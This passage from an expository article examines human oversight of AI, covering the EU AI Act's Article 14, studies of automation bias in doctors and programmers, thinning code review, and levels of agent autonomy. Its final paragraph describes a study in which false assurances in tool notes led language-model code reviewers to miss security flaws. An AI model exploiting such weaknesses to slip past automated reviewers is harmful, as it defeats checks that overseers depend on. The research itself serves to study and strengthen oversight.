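Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. He thinks the policies also do harm, because they let governments adopt flawed algorithms on the promise that somebody will catch the mistakes, and they make the overseer easy to blame when nobody does. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

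One of the AI Act's exemptions fits his argument rather well. Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk. One way to qualify is if the system follows up a completed human assessment and isn't meant to replace or influence it "without proper human review". Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias may lead the reviewer to follow the system anyway, and Article 14, which would have required the review to be effective, won't apply because the system no longer counts as high-risk.

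EU data protection law is harder to satisfy. It restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and having an employee sign off on each one may not be enough to avoid the restriction. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender's final decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions.

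The best reply to Green is that the Act does not rely on oversight alone. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, document their systems' accuracy and keep records, and Article 14 particularly targets the risks that remain after these measures. Without Article 14, the same systems would stay in use with one fewer check. *Better together* adds that involving people is a normative and political choice, which societies might make even if machines could do the overseeing.

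This is a good reason to keep Article 14, but it doesn't remove Green's worry that officials will approve a poor system because a person is watching it. That risk depends on whether regulators ask for evidence that the person catches errors. Asking for that evidence would mean adopting much of what Green proposes.

The EDPS comes close to his position in some respects. In its 2025 report, it rejects the assumption that a decision isn't automated as long as a human supervises it. It says deployers should treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The report cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience.

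In May 2026 the EDPS followed this with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment list for EU institutions. The checklist states that institutions should not put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. It also includes questions on whether operators have a maximum workload, whether they are free of other tasks while overseeing, and whether a second person independently checks high-stakes decisions.

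People in the 1993 experiments also monitored automation better when they had no other tasks, but the checklist does not cite Parasuraman, so this is a similarity rather than documented influence.

Perhaps its most useful suggestion is to plant errors regularly and record how many the operators catch. An override rate of 2% could mean the system is nearly always right or the operators are hardly looking. If an institution plants 50 errors and its operators catch 30, it knows they are missing roughly 40% of errors of that kind. The planted errors should also keep operators more alert, because they will see failures more often. But the checklist is voluntary, and the EDPS did not design it for assessing legal compliance.

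### The missing standard and the new dates

Laux and Ruschemeier doubted that lawmakers would soon rewrite Article 14, so they looked to the technical standards that European standards bodies are writing for the Act. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want the oversight standard to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias, and to hold deployers responsible as well as providers. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be ideal, but they thought standards bodies would be reluctant to impose such an expensive requirement.

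The European draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, does at least address automation bias. The German standards body DIN lists the English version as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The contents list, which DIN published in August 2026, includes one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. It also includes a clause on keeping reviewers independent in biometric identification, and that independence is most likely to determine whether the two-person rule works.

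Public consultation on the draft ended on 7 October 2026, and the text may change before it becomes final. The quality management standard is further ahead. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first finished standard for the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect in October after the Commission cited it. It covers how a provider runs its organisation but doesn't specify how alert an overseer has to be. In the meantime, Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has offered advice in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025).

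Late standards are one reason the EU has postponed the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, partly attributes the higher-than-expected burden of compliance to them. Article 14 will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The amendment also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, whereas before they had to ensure that staff knew enough. Deployers of high-risk systems must still assign oversight to people with the necessary training, but without a finished standard they have little official guidance on what that training should achieve.

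## Reliance on language models and AI agents

People can end up supervising AI without having an official oversight role. Anyone who asks a language model such as ChatGPT for advice has to decide whether to believe the answer, and anyone who gives a job to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, has to decide whether to accept the result.

Researchers describe how this reliance goes wrong in terms from Parasuraman's field, and some cite him directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, cites his 2010 review with Manzey for the claim that people's preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias. This is a slightly odd citation, because the 2010 review focused mainly on attention and gave shortcuts a smaller role.

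The same discussion describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The finding about effort fits the older experiments well, but the finding about attitudes fits less well, since Skitka's students followed an aid they thought was worse than it was.

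In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) take misuse and disuse from Parasuraman and Riley as opposite failures, and equate misuse with overreliance. They leave out the third term, abuse, although it describes some current workplaces well. They acknowledge that there is little evidence yet of how common overreliance on language models is outside experiments, which they attribute partly to a lack of good ways to measure it.

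### How a language model differs from a cockpit aid

A cockpit aid makes a few claims, each of which is right or wrong. A language model may answer a question about a lease in six paragraphs, five of them correct, and the user can accept one part and reject another. In a long conversation, there may be no single moment when the user takes the advice. Some questions, such as whether to leave a job, may have no correct answer to compare the advice with.

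The usual measures of reliance don't work when the output is an essay. One of them, "weight of advice", divides how far a person's estimate moved towards the advice by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first estimates 100, gets 200 from the machine and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This calculation needs numerical answers, which an essay doesn't provide.

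Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing people's drafts with their final texts, planting errors, and looking at outcomes. When looking at outcomes, they would count someone as over-reliant if they relied on the model and didn't get the result they wanted. Moray and Inagaki's old objection applies here. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the reliance was a mistake, because a person can rely on good advice for good reasons and be unlucky, or follow bad advice blindly and still get a good result. Planted errors avoid this problem because the researcher knows in advance which advice the person should reject.

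People often mention fluent prose as another difference. A confident, well-written answer seems likely to make readers less suspicious than a warning light would, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether fluency makes automation bias more likely.

The lack of an independent way to check the output may matter more. Skitka's students had reliable instruments to check, but a person who asks a language model to research a point of law may have to redo the research to be sure of the answer. Still, people don't always check even when they easily could. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a brief containing six court cases that a language model had invented, although the cases wouldn't have been hard for a lawyer to look up.

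### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors got recommendations without errors. The other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had deliberately added to three of the six cases.

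Doctors given the error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was presumably larger.

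Every doctor in the trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the 14-point difference may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied an aid that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Readers working without the aid detected 46% of the cancers it had failed to mark, while readers who had the aid detected 21%. Both groups saw the same images, so the missing marks led readers with the aid to miss more than half of the cancers they might otherwise have detected.

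Alberdi's readers made omission errors, while the doctors in Pakistan made commission errors. A language model can cause both at once when it confidently names the wrong disease and doesn't mention the right one.

Wrong advice from AI can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were significantly less accurate when given incorrect AI recommendations than when working unaided.

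Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures for the mammogram study that the EDPS cites. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A real product with that error rate would probably not stay in use for long, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic.

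### Approving an agent's work

In those studies the person still made the diagnosis, whereas an agent has already finished the work when the person first looks at it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent under these conditions.

Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks. An AI agent wrote the code, and the participant could read it, edit it, test it or ask the agent about it before handing it over. In two tasks the code was correct. In another two it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it contained a "silent" defect, which the checks did not catch. The researchers had told everyone that passing the checks guaranteed only that basic functions worked.

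Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

That confidence matters for the dispute over whether complacency is sensible. One participant said that the tasks seemed low-stakes and not worth much effort, which is the sort of reasoning Moray and Inagaki defend. But a person who skips a check to save time should know that the work might be wrong, and most of these participants thought it was right.

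They had also been looking, in a sense. The 43 failures break down as follows.

| Where the participant's effort ended | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check aimed at some other risk | 5 |
| A test that exposed the defect, which the participant did not recognise | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

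In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. To catch the error, the participant had to think of a new test, such as entering a charge and an equal refund to check that the balance came to zero. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose the error.

Only six of the 43 failures resemble the 1993 experiment, in which people were busy elsewhere and didn't look. The 23 general checks are harder to classify because they could reflect a lack of effort, a lack of skill or a mistaken belief that the check was good enough. Participants spent longer on the silent defects they fixed (10.8 minutes) than on the others (5.8 minutes). When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking, so an employer would learn very little about oversight by counting clicks.

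After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had turned out. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before but chose more useful tests and understood the results better. This resembles Bahner's finding that people check more thoroughly after encountering an aid's errors, although practice may explain some of the gain here.

The effect of a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, a failure that the operator notices weakens the tendency to complacency. These results suggest that a single success might restore it, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

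The agent's error rate in the experiment was also unrealistic, since two thirds of its first attempts were wrong. Detection of the silent defects ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The 39% average applies to these particular defects and shouldn't be used to estimate how often programmers catch an agent's mistakes.

### A company that doubled its output

Records from a real workplace look more reassuring, at least at first sight. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI. The share of changes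 that reversed an earlier one fell slightly.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. If these shares start from the same baseline as the volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

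The steady rate of reversals could mean that the lost reviews were not catching much, and that may be partly true. If the new code had constantly broken the product, developers would have had to undo a lot of it.

But a reversal is a late and indirect sign of a missed error. Someone has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change rather than patch it. A customer whose refund never arrives may take weeks to complain. A security hole may do no visible harm until someone exploits it, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never cause a reversal. Silent defects like those in *Looks Fine to Me* would escape this measure for some time. If people read less of the code, they may also take longer to find its defects, which would keep the reversal rate down.

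He and colleagues also looked for follow-up repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same codebase. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out problems that develop more slowly.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely. Reviewers at this company wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones, and took about 20% longer to review them. Review seems to have thinned more because of the volume of work than because reviewers place special trust in AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in another set of pull requests. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46% for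 changes made without it.

"Abuse", meaning automation without proper thought for the people affected, would be a useful word here. The company set a target for output and measured progress by counting finished changes, and each reviewer's load doubled. He and colleagues don't accuse the company of abuse, but they recommend that companies plan review capacity, set targets for how thorough reviews should be, and decide in advance which changes can go through without a human reviewer.

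### Levels of autonomy for agents

Deciding which actions need a person's approval is an old problem in automation, and some researchers have returned to the old approach of dividing automation into levels. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent as needed. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and gives advice and preferences when asked. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a step that needs consent. An observer watches and can stop the agent.

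Like the ten-level scale in the 2000 model, the scheme ranges from a person making the decisions to a machine acting alone. It also treats autonomy as a design choice, as the model does, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask permission.

The fit is loose, however, because the old scale rates a single decision and an agent may make hundreds. When the human is an approver, the agent needs consent for a few actions (level 5) and takes the rest without asking (level 7 or above). The amount of human oversight then depends on which actions the designer decides need consent. The five roles also merge the four functions that the 2000 model separates. A company might reasonably let an agent read any file but change none without permission, and a single level would not show that difference.

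The level of automation also does little to predict how well the person will do the job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, everyone had the same role and powers, but their success varied widely from task to task.

### Comparing the remedies

A well-known remedy for overreliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of forcing people to think in an experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. The measures reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so software companies have a reason not to use them.

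This remedy also transfers poorly to agents. A doctor can write down a diagnosis before reading the machine's, but a programmer who writes the code first no longer needs the agent. An easier version might be to write down what could go wrong, and how to test for it, before seeing the agent's work. The failures in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that this could help, though the study did not test it.

Another remedy is for the AI to show when it is unsure. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and were more accurate overall. Vaguer wording such as "it's not clear" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

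The experimenters could choose which answers expressed doubt. A real model has to express doubt mainly when it is wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that current models can't do this reliably. Hedging every answer would be as uninformative as an alarm that sounds all day.

Making answers easier to check has the broadest support. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in 2023 with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI, and found that people relied on wrong answers less when the AI's explanations made checking easy. The labelling experiment with 2,784 people also supports this, as does the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Explanations that don't make checking easier are less useful. According to the same review, they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase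 trust in wrong advice.

Easy checks also suit someone who rations attention sensibly, because more checks are worth doing when each takes less effort. But a maze is a much smaller task than reviewing a week's worth of an agent's code, and nobody in these experiments had to supervise work on that scale.

### Overseers who cannot verify

All these remedies assume that a person who looks carefully can tell whether the machine's output is correct. Parasuraman and Manzey explicitly exclude from their model people who follow a machine because they lack the knowledge to verify it. They don't count such people as complacent, since closer attention would not reveal the error.

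Some programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were near this limit. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 57% for advanced programmers, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. One participant accepted code after testing it, without fully understanding how it worked.

When an AI is more accurate than its overseer, overruling it can make the results worse. Suppose the AI answers 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, its overseer answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23 questions in 100, and the AI will be right on 19 of those. An overseer who overrules the AI every time they disagree will reduce accuracy from 95% to 80%. To improve on the AI's answers, the overseer has to identify the four questions it gets wrong, and careful attention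 won't help much without separate evidence about which ones they are.

Overseers can sometimes get evidence of whether an answer is right, because checking it can be much easier than producing it. Someone who couldn't have written a billing program can still enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance is zero. Oversight therefore depends on whether the overseer can verify the work, not on whether they could do it. Even where a good test exists, most of the attention model still applies, because the person has to remember to run the test and a more reliable machine makes fewer errors to remind them.

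Without such a test, the model's account of how inattention grows may still describe what people do, but it no longer shows that they are making a mistake. Bahner's benchmark cannot be applied either, because nobody can list the checks a diligent overseer should have made.

More people may reach this point as they get out of practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of clinicians who had used AI to find tumours for about three months. Their detection rate without it had dropped by about 6 percentage points.

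Companies can hand the checking to another AI system, as the company that He and colleagues studied largely did. Researchers have begun to test whether these AI reviewers over-rely on tools themselves. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. A false assurance that the code contained a necessary safeguard lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposed problem. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Making one of them verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.
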